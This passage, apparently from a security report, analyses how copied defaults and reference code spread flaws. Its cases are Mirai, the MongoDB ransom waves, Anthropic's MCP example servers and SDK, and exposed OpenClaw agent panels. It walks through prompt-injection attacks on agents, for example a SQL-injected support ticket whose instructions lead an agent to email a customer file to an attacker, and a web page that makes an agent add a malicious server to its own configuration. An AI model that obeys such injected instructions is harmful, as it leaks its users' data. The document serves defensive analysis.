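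Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked the outbreak by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's distinctive traffic. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices within 20 hours of appearing on 1 August 2016. The total was between 200,000 and 300,000 in September and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, but only after a new variant had begun to exploit a software flaw in home routers. The September figure is therefore the better measure of how many infections factory passwords alone allowed.

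The devices Mirai infected came from dozens of manufacturers and ran different software on different hardware, but they were still a monoculture in Geer's sense because they shared a weakness, a short list of passwords. Ranum's objection to the Windows argument, that the machines differed too much for one attack to work on all of them, would have seemed even stronger here, but Mirai only needed a working login. Unlike most copies of a support agent, the devices could also attack one another, so each infection could lead to more, as with the older worms.

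Mirai mostly harmed people who didn't own the devices. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One attack on security journalist Brian Krebs's site exceeded 600 gigabits per second. Another disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach.

Changes to the devices came slowly. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended random passwords and network ports closed by default, and California and the United Kingdom later outlawed factory passwords shared by every unit. In the short term, network companies seem to have done more to reduce infections than owners or manufacturers. Infections had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, with the sharpest declines within particular networks. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which is hard to explain by thousands of households changing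 their passwords.

### Open databases and the MongoDB ransom wave

On some systems, a newly installed copy of the database program MongoDB accepted connections from anywhere on the internet without asking for a password. Anyone who found it could read, change or delete its contents. Sophos' *Thousands of MongoDB databases compromised and held to ransom* (2017) explains that users were supposed to read the manual and turn on access control after installation, but many didn't.

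The problem was public knowledge long before the attacks. In December 2015, John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for devices and services reachable over the internet, counted at least 35,000 open MongoDB databases (eWEEK, 2017). By 10 January 2017, Shodan listed more than 52,000 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017).

By then criminals had started erasing the databases and leaving ransom notes in their place. SiliconANGLE's *27,000 MongoDB database installations hijacked, held for ransom* (2017) reports that the number of hijacked databases rose from 200 at the start of January to 2,000 by 3 January, 10,500 by 6 January and 27,000 by 9 January. A day later, a researcher who was helping victims put the number at 29,000 or more. Rival gangs replaced one another's ransom notes, so victims who paid often sent money to somebody who had never held their data, and hardly any of them got their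 data back.

This is close to the pattern that the earlier arithmetic predicts for correlated failures. Tens of thousands of databases had been open for at least a year with only scattered losses, and then a large share of them failed within ten days, although nothing about them had changed. The researcher, Niall Merrigan, compared it to a gold rush in which "everyone was sold the same map", and suspected that somebody had worked out a method of extortion that was then shared, sold or leaked.

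The attackers also reached a far larger share of their possible victims than the Storm worm, which infected 1% at most. Estimates of the number of open databases run from 52,000 to 99,000, so 29,000 losses amount to about 30% to 55% of them. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Schneier's figure for Storm was a share of all possible victims, including those with good protection, whereas the MongoDB figure is a share of databases already known to be open. The MongoDB figure therefore leaves out databases that firms' precautions had kept closed, and the ones it counts had little left to stop an attack.

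A second wave followed in September 2017. BleepingComputer's *Massive Wave of MongoDB Ransom Attacks Makes 26,000 New Victims* (2017) attributes 22,000 of the new victims to one group.

MongoDB, the company behind the program, changed the default in two steps. From version 2.6, which predates the attacks, the official packages for the main families of Linux accepted connections only from the machine they ran on, but copies installed in other ways still accepted connections from other machines by default. In version 3.6, released after the second wave, MongoDB extended the restriction to every copy. *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, by Ottenheimer, gives the company's explanation that users liked the easy installation but also expected a secure default.

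A database that serves other machines has to accept connections from them, so the release notes for the safer version explained how to lift the restriction on remote connections, but they didn't first tell readers to set a password. Someone pointed out in MongoDB's issue tracker that a reader who followed the notes could expose the database again, and a later edition of the page opens with a warning.

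### Why people keep defaults

A system with an unsafe default usually works normally. A database stores data just as reliably without a password, and a website with a published key looks the same to its owner as one with a secret key. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because it checks whether the system does what its owner wants, so the owner may not notice anything wrong until a ransom note arrives.

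Changing the setting also takes knowledge and effort. A camera buyer may not know that Telnet exists, let alone that it has its own password. Someone running a group of web servers has to generate a key and install it on every one, while the sample is ready to use. F5's *Default Passwords Are Not the Biggest Part of the IoT Botnet Problem* cites a survey in which 40% of Americans said they were too lazy to follow basic security advice, found it inconvenient or didn't really care. F5 sells security products, and survey answers are a rough guide to behaviour. The article's stronger point is that some customers can't change their router settings because the internet provider has locked them.

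The operators who copied the machine keys had read the instructions and followed them, in some cases too literally, so laziness doesn't explain their mistake well. A value in an official guide seems to have the publisher's approval, and a reader who doesn't understand it has good reason to leave it alone, since changing it might break something. Ryan Dewhurst of the security company watchTowr told CyberScoop that both sides were at fault, because users should know not to copy a public key and Sitecore should have warned them adequately. He also mentioned a common alternative, printing a placeholder such as "PUT_YOUR_KEY_HERE". Unlike a realistic key, a placeholder makes it obvious that the reader has to supply a value.

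Incentives matter too. Mirai's victims were mostly other people's websites, so the owner of an infected camera had little reason to look for the problem. The database owners bore their own losses and still left the databases open, which suggests that many didn't know about the danger or didn't think the contents were worth protecting. According to DBTA's *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB*, most of the insecure installations were probably for testing or development. Some weren't, including CloudPets' database, from which a hacker stole 10 gigabytes of private information.

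The shoe shop could keep an open administrators' page for any of these reasons.

### Why copies outlive corrections

Correcting a tutorial or a quickstart's web page protects only future readers. Unruh and colleagues set out to notify the people who wrote the flawed tutorials, but notifying them couldn't fix the eight applications that already contained the code. Earlier research they cite found the same problem in copied code generally.

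Published keys are even harder to correct. Deleting an example key from Microsoft's documentation doesn't make it secret again, because attackers and forum users already have it. The only fix is for each site to replace its key. Replacing the key doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so Microsoft also recommends fully investigating any web-facing server that had a published key.

People also copy from copies. The 2003 example spread through forum answers that Microsoft doesn't control, so a correction to the original page wouldn't have reached the people reading those answers. Models that generate code can also reproduce published secrets.

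Whether a correction reaches existing systems depends on how the publisher can still reach them or their owners. Sitecore could write to its customers. When the late Mirai variant attacked its customers' routers in November 2016, Deutsche Telekom repaired them through an automatic update, with little effort from their owners. The makers of most other infected devices could not update them automatically, and often could not find out who owned them. Restarting an infected camera removed Mirai from its memory but left the factory password in place, so the camera could be infected again.

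For the vendor of the support-agent quickstart, the package is the nearest thing to such a channel, and the pasted harness code has none.

### How one search finds many copies

Copying also saves attackers the work of finding victims one by one. An attacker who knows what the copies have in common can automate the search for them. A single Shodan query listed the open MongoDB databases, and Mirai tried 62 logins against random addresses. A machine key isn't visible from outside, but a computer can quickly try a list of 3,000 published keys.

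Flawed code takes only a little more effort to find. Unruh and colleagues limited themselves to what a modest attacker would have, an ordinary PC and a home broadband connection. GitHub's limit on requests was the main thing that slowed their downloads. About one match in seven proved vulnerable, so a person still had to read the results, but the passages were short enough to judge quickly. This is close to the scalable kind of attack described earlier.

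Such searches don't find every copy. The PHP templates missed code that programmers had rearranged and could only search public code. Mirai couldn't enter a camera whose owner had changed the password. Searches most reliably find copies that nobody has changed, and the owners of those copies are also the least likely to be watching for an attack.

Defenders can run the same searches. Microsoft published hashes (fingerprints computed from the disclosed keys) and a script that compares them with the keys on a company's own servers. The company learns whether it has a disclosed key, and the hashes don't give attackers the keys themselves. A vendor could do something similar for a flawed quickstart by publishing a distinctive fragment of the faulty code for firms to look for. The shoe shop would still have to hear about it and run the check, while an attacker who can recognise the flaw from the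 shop's public chat page doesn't need the shop to do anything.

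## What happened when reference code for agent tools proved flawed?

Between June 2025 and April 2026, four security companies each described a flaw in code that Anthropic had published for connecting agents to tools through MCP. Three of the flaws were in example servers, one each for the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the version-control program Git. The fourth, if it is a flaw, is in the official SDKs, in the code that starts an MCP server on the agent's own machine.

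| Code | How people got it | What the flaw allowed | Anthropic's response | Could a fix reach the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite server | Fork or package | Planting instructions for an agent in its database | Out of scope, because the code was an archived demo | There was no fix to send |
| Postgres server | Package, container or fork | Changing a database that the agent should only read | Corrected the source code, then archived it | Yes, through the package, but Anthropic never released it |
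| Git server | Package or fork | Reading and deleting files and, with a second server, running programs | Turned down the first report, then accepted a later one and fixed the code | Yes, for anyone who updates the package |
| SDK launch code | Inside other companies' products | Running any command, if a product lets outsiders choose it | Expected behaviour | A change to the SDKs could reach products that update them |

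### From a support ticket to a stolen customer file

The SQLite server had the same kind of SQL injection flaw as the order-lookup tool in the shoe shop's quickstart, according to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*. The usual protection is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with blanks and sends the values separately, so the database never runs a value as part of the command. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has listed this remedy first for more than a decade.

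Trend Micro illustrated the danger with a support agent that keeps its tickets in SQLite.

1. An attacker fills in the firm's public web form. The message contains text that ends the ticket early and adds a second ticket, written by the attacker.

2. The database stores both tickets and marks the second one "open". The firm screens tickets for prompt injection while they are "pending", so this ticket skips the screening.

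3. A support engineer or a bot tells an agent to deal with the open tickets. The agent reads the attacker's ticket, which contains instructions in ordinary language.

4. The agent follows the instructions and uses its email tool to send the customer file to the attacker.

An ordinary SQL injection gives an attacker some control over the database, but here the attacker also gained the use of the agent's other tools, including an email account. The theft also depends on the firm's choices, because the firm let the agent send email without approval and treat every open ticket as safe.

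Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, 13 days after Anthropic had archived the server. Anthropic replied that the code was out of scope because it was an archived demo, and planned no patch. Trend Micro accepts that Anthropic had clearly labelled the code as a reference implementation not meant for production. The archive of Model Context Protocol servers now carries a notice that it will receive no security updates.

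A volunteer had already proposed a change to the server in the Model Context Protocol (2025) repository. The volunteer pointed out that the tool for writing to the database blocked only one type of command, and restricted it to three permitted types. A maintainer replied that the server had moved to the archive to reduce maintenance work. The change probably wouldn't have stopped Trend Micro's attack, because it checked only how a command began, and the attacker's text appears in the middle of a legitimate command to add a ticket.

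Everyone with a copy therefore had to repair it themselves, and Trend Micro published a checklist for doing so. At least one developer repaired theirs. *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)*, an extended version of the server, gained tests for SQL injection after its developer saw the flaw in the news, and further protection in September 2025. Reinstalling the original doesn't help, because the newest release on PyPI's *A simple SQLite MCP server* page dates from April 2025, before Trend Micro's report.

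### The Postgres fix that never became a release

Anthropic designed the Postgres server to let an agent read a database without changing it. The server placed every query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which Postgres blocks all writes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how a query could bypass this protection. The server accepted several commands in one query, so the first could end the transaction and the next would run without the restriction.

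In Datadog's example, an attacker asks a chatbot to run a query in preparation for a database migration, and the query deletes every table. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has one.

A read-only database account would have prevented the deletion, and Datadog recommends using one in any case. But the server also reused its connections, so an attacker could still change a connection setting, such as the time limit for queries, and make other users' queries fail. The full fix took only a few lines of code, which allow one command per query and close the connection afterwards.

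Even a repaired server isn't completely read-only. The README of a rival product, reproduced in Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp*, warns that a read-only transaction doesn't block functions that act outside the data, such as one that ends another user's session. The database account's permissions have to block those functions.

A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog independently reported it on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. On 9 April Datadog sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a fork, and Zed released a fixed version that day. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the server on 29 May, six months after the first report, but it didn't publish the corrected code as a package.

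The sample configuration in the Model Context Protocol README starts the Postgres server by its package name without specifying a version. Anyone who copied that line would probably have received a fixed version the next time their computer fetched the package, even if they didn't know about the flaw.

In July 2025 Anthropic marked the package as deprecated on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. People can still install a deprecated package. They get a warning when they do, but may not see it if an agent's application starts the server in the background. In a GitHub issue, wei (2026) pointed out that by 30 May 2026 the package had gone 541 days without a release. Its listing also had no link to the source code, which left users without an obvious place to report problems.

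Neither Trend Micro nor Datadog gives a CVE number for the flaw it describes, so security scanners may miss both, even at firms that installed the servers as packages.

### A maintained server, fixed after six months

The Git server is again on Anthropic's list of current examples in the later Model Context Protocol documentation, but an older fork of the project's repository lists it as archived. Somebody relying on the fork's README could reasonably conclude that no more fixes were coming.

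Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws. The company's researchers began finding them by reading the code.

- An operator could restrict the server to one folder, but the server never checked that a request stayed within it.

- The server could turn any folder into a Git repository, including one that held login keys. An agent could then use ordinary Git commands to read the files there.

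- The tool for comparing versions passed the agent's text straight to Git's command line. Git could interpret the text as an option, and one of its options overwrites a file.

An attacker could exploit all three through prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in a project's README. The consequences were worse if the agent also had Anthropic's file server or another way to write files. A repository's settings file can name a program for Git to run whenever it processes certain files, so an agent that can create a repository and write that file can make Git run an attacker's program. Each server has a legitimate use by itself, so someone reviewing them separately could miss the danger of installing both.

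Cyata's first report, on 24 June 2025, covered the unchecked folders. Anthropic marked it as informative the next day, meaning it didn't accept the report as a vulnerability. Cyata looked for more serious consequences and sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case later that month, accepted it in September and fixed the code on 17 December, with three CVEs.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fix makes the server follow any shortcuts to find a requested folder's real location, then check that it lies inside the permitted folder. Anthropic also removed the tool for creating repositories.

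Anthropic handled this server much better than the other two, and did more than its published rules suggested. One version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* rules out rewards for finding flaws in the reference servers, and another makes the repository ineligible for vulnerability reports. A researcher who read either version might not have sent a second report.

The fix to Anthropic's Git MCP server doesn't automatically reach forks or pasted copies. This matters because the server is "the one developers are expected to copy", as Cyata's chief executive Shahar Tal put it in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026).

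A firm deciding how urgently to update would have found conflicting severity ratings. SiliconANGLE reports that GitHub rated the flaws medium and GitLab rated them high because they used different versions of the same scoring system. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists all three flaws as critical.

### A command field in the official SDKs

MCP can connect an agent to a server over a network or through standard input and output (STDIO). With STDIO, the agent's application starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it. To start the program, the SDK runs whatever command is set in the application's configuration. If the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

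This made sense in MCP's original setting, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a single application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a program on the same computer. The person who filled in the field controlled the computer and could have run the command anyway. The danger arises when another product lets strangers fill in the field.

OX Security found many products that had inherited a flaw from reference code. Its researchers began with GPT Researcher, a research agent that lets users add MCP servers, and found that it ran any command they entered. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they first suspected a library from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, but that library was passing the command to Anthropic's SDK. GPT Researcher had inherited the behaviour through two layers of other developers'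 code.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways in which an attacker could reach the field.

- Some web products have a settings page that accepts a command. IBM's LangFlow, a tool for building agents, gave every visitor the token needed to use that page, so an attacker didn't even need an account.

- Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain programs to run, but one of the permitted programs can itself run other commands.

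- DocsGPT and Letta offered only network connections on their pages, but their servers still accepted a STDIO command from anyone who altered the request.

- In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent add a server to its own configuration. The editor then ran the command without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code and other coding assistants require at least one approval, though the user may not understand what they are approving.

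OX's advisory lists 12 CVEs for individual products built on Anthropic's SDK, and five more that other researchers had reported for the same underlying behaviour. None of the 12 is for the SDK itself, so a developer who checks the SDK for known flaws will not find this one.

### Is running the command a flaw?

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, and Anthropic declined. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, considered it a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that most of this account comes from OX, and that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected".

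In a longer statement to OX, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said this wasn't a valid vulnerability, since the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. That is a reasonable answer for Claude Code, which asks for approval first, but it doesn't address LangFlow's settings page, where a stranger may enter the command without the machine owner's approval.

OX received answers similar to Anthropic's from LangChain, NVIDIA and a group at Amazon's cloud business, among others. Some said their code only passes messages along, and others said their product is meant to run users' commands.

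Hirschberg (2026) gives the fullest defence, in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company, accepts that OX found real bugs in the downstream products. But he argues that developers' tools have run commands from configuration files for years. Installing an npm package can run a command chosen by its author, and so can opening a folder in a popular code editor. MCP's safeguards are about average by comparison, because applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor ask for approval of each server and need a restart. In his view, the flaw lies wherever untrusted input reaches the command field.

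Hirschberg also helps OX's case by pointing out that all these tools assume a person has looked at the file before the computer acts on it, which may not be true when an agent can edit its own configuration. He thinks every such tool now needs stronger checks, and suggests asking for approval again whenever a file changes.

In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security argues that one change upstream would protect everyone, while the present approach requires thousands of developers to discover the danger separately. It proposes that developers could preset a list of commands for users to choose from, or that the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on a setting with "unsafe" in its name.

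The evidence on what developers do supports OX's position. He et al. examined 24 CVEs in MCP software published up to February 2026 and found that 18 involved insufficient input checks. The sample is small and includes only reported flaws, but it suggests that many developers don't do the checking Anthropic expects.

However, OX overstates what an upstream change could achieve. The change would reach a product only when its developers updated the SDK. A general list of permitted programs would also have the weakness that OX exploited in Flowise, unless it restricted what those programs could do. The "unsafe" setting seems more useful. Products that need to run users' commands could still do so, but their developers would have to choose the setting deliberately, and developers who had exposed the field by accident would find out.

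### What has changed since

VentureBeat reports that nine days after OX first contacted Anthropic, in January 2026, the company added a warning to its security policy to use STDIO adapters with caution. OX's researchers said the warning fixed nothing.

The Model Context Protocol project's current security page refers to a list of behaviours the maintainers consider intentional and therefore don't accept as vulnerabilities. It also commits the maintainers of each official SDK to check whether a flaw reported in theirs affects the others. That should help with ordinary bugs that several SDKs share, but won't help with behaviour the maintainers regard as correct.

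A new version of the MCP specification, the largest revision since the launch, followed on 28 July 2026. In *The MCP 2026-07-28 Release Candidate*, Vaughan (2026) found that it changed a lot for servers on a network but nothing operational for STDIO servers, whose configuration still contains a command. The final version gives tools a standard way to pause and ask the user for confirmation. Vaughan (2026) gives the example of a tool that asks before it deploys software. The server is already running when a tool pauses, so the confirmation comes too late to stop a malicious launch command.

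Developers of individual products have therefore made most of the repairs. LiteLLM, a gateway through which firms send requests to many models, is a well-documented example. According to *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), it now starts only seven named programs, and only administrators can use the pages for testing a new server. The restriction to administrators probably matters more, since the seven programs include npx, which OX used to get around Flowise's list.

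VentureBeat counted fixes from LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng by 1 May, but could not confirm any for Windsurf or Langchain-Chatchat. A firm that patches one product is still exposed through any other product that passes untrusted commands to the SDK.

### What the counts measure

The coverage of these cases included some very large numbers, none of which is a count of vulnerable agents.

| Figure | Case | What it counts |
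|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | SQLite | Forks of a repository |
| 21,000 a week in August 2025 | Postgres | Times that a computer fetched the package from npm |
| 150 million | STDIO | Downloads of all the affected packages added together |
| 7,000 | STDIO | Servers with public addresses and STDIO switched on |
| 200,000 | STDIO | An extrapolation from the 7,000 |
| 915 | STDIO | LangFlow installations that Shodan could see |
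| 6 | STDIO | Live services on which OX ran a command |

Trend Micro writes that developers forked the SQLite server more than 5,000 times, but that figure almost certainly covers Anthropic's whole collection of example servers. GitHub counts forks of a whole repository, and Anthropic kept the SQLite server in the same repository as the other examples. On the MCP Servers directory page *Sqlite*, the GitHub link shows 5,900 forks for the repository called "servers".

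Many of those forks contain the flawed SQLite code, but their owners may never have run it. Some will have wanted a different server, and others will have forked the repository to propose a change, since the README encourages everyone to contribute. The fork count also leaves out anyone who installed the SQLite package or pasted its code. The number of vulnerable agents could therefore be far below 5,000 or, less plausibly, above it. Trend Micro's statement that many copies are likely in production is a guess.

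Downloads of the Postgres package have grown since Anthropic deprecated it. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* recorded 81,935 downloads in a month before the deprecation, or about 19,000 a week. In 2026, Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* showed 61,057 downloads in a week, and another Socket reading showed 63,270. The weekly figure has roughly tripled since Datadog's article.

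The downloads are good evidence that people kept using the package after it was deprecated, but they don't show how many agents depend on it. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* points out that automated builds and mirrors inflate download counts. For example, 63,000 downloads a week could come from 63,000 new installations or from 9,000 machines that each fetch the package once a day. Downloads can also undercount use, because a server with a saved copy may run for months without fetching another.

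Container figures are even easier to misread. A later Ecosyste.ms record for the Postgres package shows just over 5 million downloads through Docker, a common system for packaging software with everything it needs, but only one Docker image that uses the package. Datadog counted about 1,000 downloads a week for the image of the Postgres server itself, and at that rate 5 million would take almost a century. The total most likely belongs to some other popular image that includes the package.

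The STDIO figures have similar problems. OX's 150 million adds up downloads of many packages over time, so it counts the same developer repeatedly. The 7,000 comes from scanning the internet and is closer to a count of real systems, but a server with a public address and STDIO switched on is vulnerable only if an outsider can get a command into its configuration. The estimate of 200,000 assumes that the servers OX could see are representative of those it couldn't, although servers inside company networks are harder to attack. The six live services are the most reliable figure, because OX ran commands on them.

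### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown convincingly that the flaws are exploitable. Datadog published a working demonstration for Postgres, and Cyata described each step for Git. There is much less evidence that criminals have used them. Trend Micro and Datadog report no victims, and in early 2026 the security company Aviatrix noted that nobody had confirmed an attack using the Git flaws. The lack of reported attacks is only weak reassurance, because if an agent emails a customer file to a stranger, its owner may blame the model and never look for a flaw in the database server.

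Someone also exploited the Postgres server's popularity by publishing a malicious npm package with nearly the same name as the official one, which OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded in June 2026. The package ran when installed and sent the computer's name to an outside address. This attack relied on people mistyping or misremembering the package name and was unrelated to the SQL flaw.

The STDIO case is the only one of the four with a confirmed attack. On 8 June 2026, the US agency CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and gave federal agencies until 22 June to act, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). The flaw was in the two test pages that LiteLLM had restricted to administrators in its April fix. As with the Slammer worm, the fix was available before the attacks became known.

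LiteLLM had reassured its users in April that an attacker would need a valid key to exploit the flaw, but that protection later failed for some of them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Horizon3.ai combined the flaw with another in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, and could then run commands without a key. A successful attacker could take the passwords and model-provider keys that LiteLLM stores. It isn't known whether the real attackers used this combination, who they were or how many installations they reached.

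## How did thousands of OpenClaw agents become reachable from the internet?

The flaws in Anthropic's example servers were in code, but a shared setup can also expose many deployments even when most of the code is sound. This happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone on the internet could find the control panels of tens of thousands of copies. Security companies still disagree about whether the software's defaults were to blame.

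OpenClaw began as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) reports that it gained more than 60,000 GitHub stars in the four days after the second renaming. According to the paper, OpenClaw appealed to people because they could install it without knowing how to program and then give it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. By August it had more than 370,000 stars, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026).

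### What an intruder could reach

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects the agent to its chat apps and its owner's browser. It serves the control panel as a web page, normally on port 18789. (A port is a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections.) The panel does the same job as the administrators' page in the shoe shop's quickstart.

SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* lists what somebody who took over an instance would gain. The agent stores passwords and keys for other services, and it can often read the owner's files, including login keys for other computers. An intruder could send messages as the owner, use websites where the owner is already logged in, and read everything the agent remembers about the owner. The agent's built-in scheduler would also help the intruder keep access. An open agent can therefore expose every account it uses, not just its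 own contents as an open MongoDB database did, though how much it exposes depends on what its owner connected to it.

### What the scans counted

Scanning companies such as Censys connect to addresses across the internet and record the responses. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports finding 21,639 pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control" on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Three days later, the security company Hunt.io searched for the same titles and the newer "OpenClaw Control" and found about 17,500 pages, according to its *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026).

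On 9 February, SecurityScorecard published a much larger count of 40,214 exposed instances on 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Three days later, Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the company's updated total was more than 135,000.

Two later counts used Censys data. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a 31 March search limited to machines that Censys had just scanned. In October, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the number of exposed AI systems of all kinds had grown by 63% in nine months. ClawBeat's summary of that article gives the figure for OpenClaw.

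| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Exposed instances | What the search looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Two page titles |
| 3 February | Hunt.io | About 17,500 | Three page titles |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | The icon in the browser tab |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard's updated total | More than 135,000 | A continuously updated scan |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | 63,070 | Censys's label for OpenClaw, on four ports |
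| October | Censys, as summarised by ClawBeat | More than 54,000 | Control panels |

Some of the difference between the counts is real growth, because people were installing OpenClaw faster than the companies could publish. The search method also matters a great deal. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by searching for the page title, and reached 40,214 only by searching for the icon. Of those, 23,505 showed an active control panel. The three early scans agree fairly well on this narrower measure, with counts between 17,500 and 24,000.

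An instance also isn't the same as a machine, since one address can answer on several ports and appear several times. SecurityScorecard says that removing duplicates from its 40,000 icon matches left 4,574 addresses whose network it could fully identify. Its shares for the hosting companies add up to more than 150%, so some addresses must be in more than one group. These figures show that exposure was widespread, but they can't establish its exact extent.

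Later reports gave much larger numbers. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys for OpenClaw and got almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times's summary of a VentureBeat interview. This is hard to reconcile with the preview of Censys's annual report, which counted about 294,000 addresses that exposed any of 43 AI tools (Censys, 2026). Maor's search may have counted several records for each machine.

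There is no reliable evidence that exposure fell that spring. CyberDesserts calculates a 53% drop in six weeks by comparing the March figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but those numbers come from different companies using different methods. Judging by the Censys figures alone, exposure roughly tripled between January and March and was only a little lower in October. Even those figures aren't strictly comparable, because the March search covered only port 18789 and three others. In February Hunt.io had found fewer than half of its instances on port 18789 and most of the rest on the ordinary web ports, so the March search could have missed about as many instances as it found.

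### Exposed does not mean compromised

A control panel that shows up in a scan may still be closed to strangers. Censys found that most of the instances it saw required a token, a secret that works like a password, so an outsider would need the token or a software flaw to get in. SecurityScorecard lists weak or missing authentication among the problems but doesn't count the panels that had no authentication.

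SecurityScorecard first linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, and later 53,300. It explains that a match means the organisation hosting the instance had appeared in past breach records. An agent on a rented server could therefore match because of a breach at the hosting company years before OpenClaw existed. SiliconANGLE (2026) took the first number as a sign that intruders had already compromised some of these environments, but a match doesn't show that.

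Jeremy Turner, SecurityScorecard's head of threat intelligence, described attacks on the exposed instances as "only a matter of time", which implies that his team had not yet seen any. On 31 March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789, which OpenClaw uses, and classified 3,282 of them as malicious, though CyberDesserts points out that other software uses the port too. A decoy server run for the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products between 10 March and 13 April. These counts don't measure how many agents intruders entered.

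### Did OpenClaw listen to the whole internet by default?

A program that accepts network connections must be configured to listen on specific addresses. If it listens on 127.0.0.1, called localhost or loopback, only programs on the same computer can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network the computer is attached to, including the internet if the computer has a public address.

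SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw listened on 0.0.0.0 (all network interfaces) "out of the box" and attributes the 40,000 exposed instances to this default. Constantinescu repeats the claim. But Censys says OpenClaw listened only locally by default and that its documentation told people to reach a remote copy through an encrypted tunnel.

The best evidence comes from a community review of the code, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which quotes the line that set the gateway's address in version 2026.2.6-3. The gateway used the address given on the command line, or the one in the configuration file if there was none, and defaulted to loopback if neither was set. It would not start on an address other than loopback unless the operator had set a token or password.

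The project's Docker recipe was different because a Docker container has its own private network. A gateway that accepts connections only from inside its container can't be reached even from the computer it runs on, so the recipe made the gateway accept outside connections too. SecurityScorecard's claim was correct for this recipe but not for an ordinary installation of that version.

The review has a gap, because 78% of the instances with a visible title were running under one of the older names and probably had older code, which the review acknowledges may have been more permissive. On 26 January the developers had tightened the check at startup. Before then, the gateway refused to listen on a wider address only if authentication was turned off. Afterwards, it required an actual token or password. Two other sources suggest the older versions also listened only locally by default. Censys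 described this default when most instances still had the old names, and a GitLab advisory covering every version up to 2026.2.9 also describes loopback as the default.

### How a local default ends up on the internet

If an ordinary installation listened only locally, something else must have opened many of these instances, and containers are one likely route. Listening on 0.0.0.0 inside a container exposes nothing until the host computer publishes the port, which Docker recipes commonly do so that the owner can open the control panel. OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the project's current guide, warns that Docker routes traffic for published ports around the path that UFW, a popular Linux firewall tool, normally controls. The port can therefore stay exposed even when UFW shows a rule blocking it.

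Reverse proxies can also expose gateways. A reverse proxy is a web server that passes visitors' requests to a program behind it, so it can make a gateway public even if the gateway listens only locally. Hunt.io found 47% of instances on port 18789, 30% on port 80 and 19% on port 443. The last two are the standard web ports, and Hunt.io took their use as a sign that many operators had proxies. OpenClaw's default can't by itself explain the instances on ports 80 and 443, because somebody had to choose the port or copy a setup that used it.

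A badly configured proxy could also weaken the login. According to the community review, the gateway at that time deliberately required no authentication when it listened only locally, because it trusted anyone already on the machine. A proxy on the same machine also connects locally, so a stranger's request sent through it could look like the owner's. Tenable, a security company, advised early users to set a gateway password and check their proxies.

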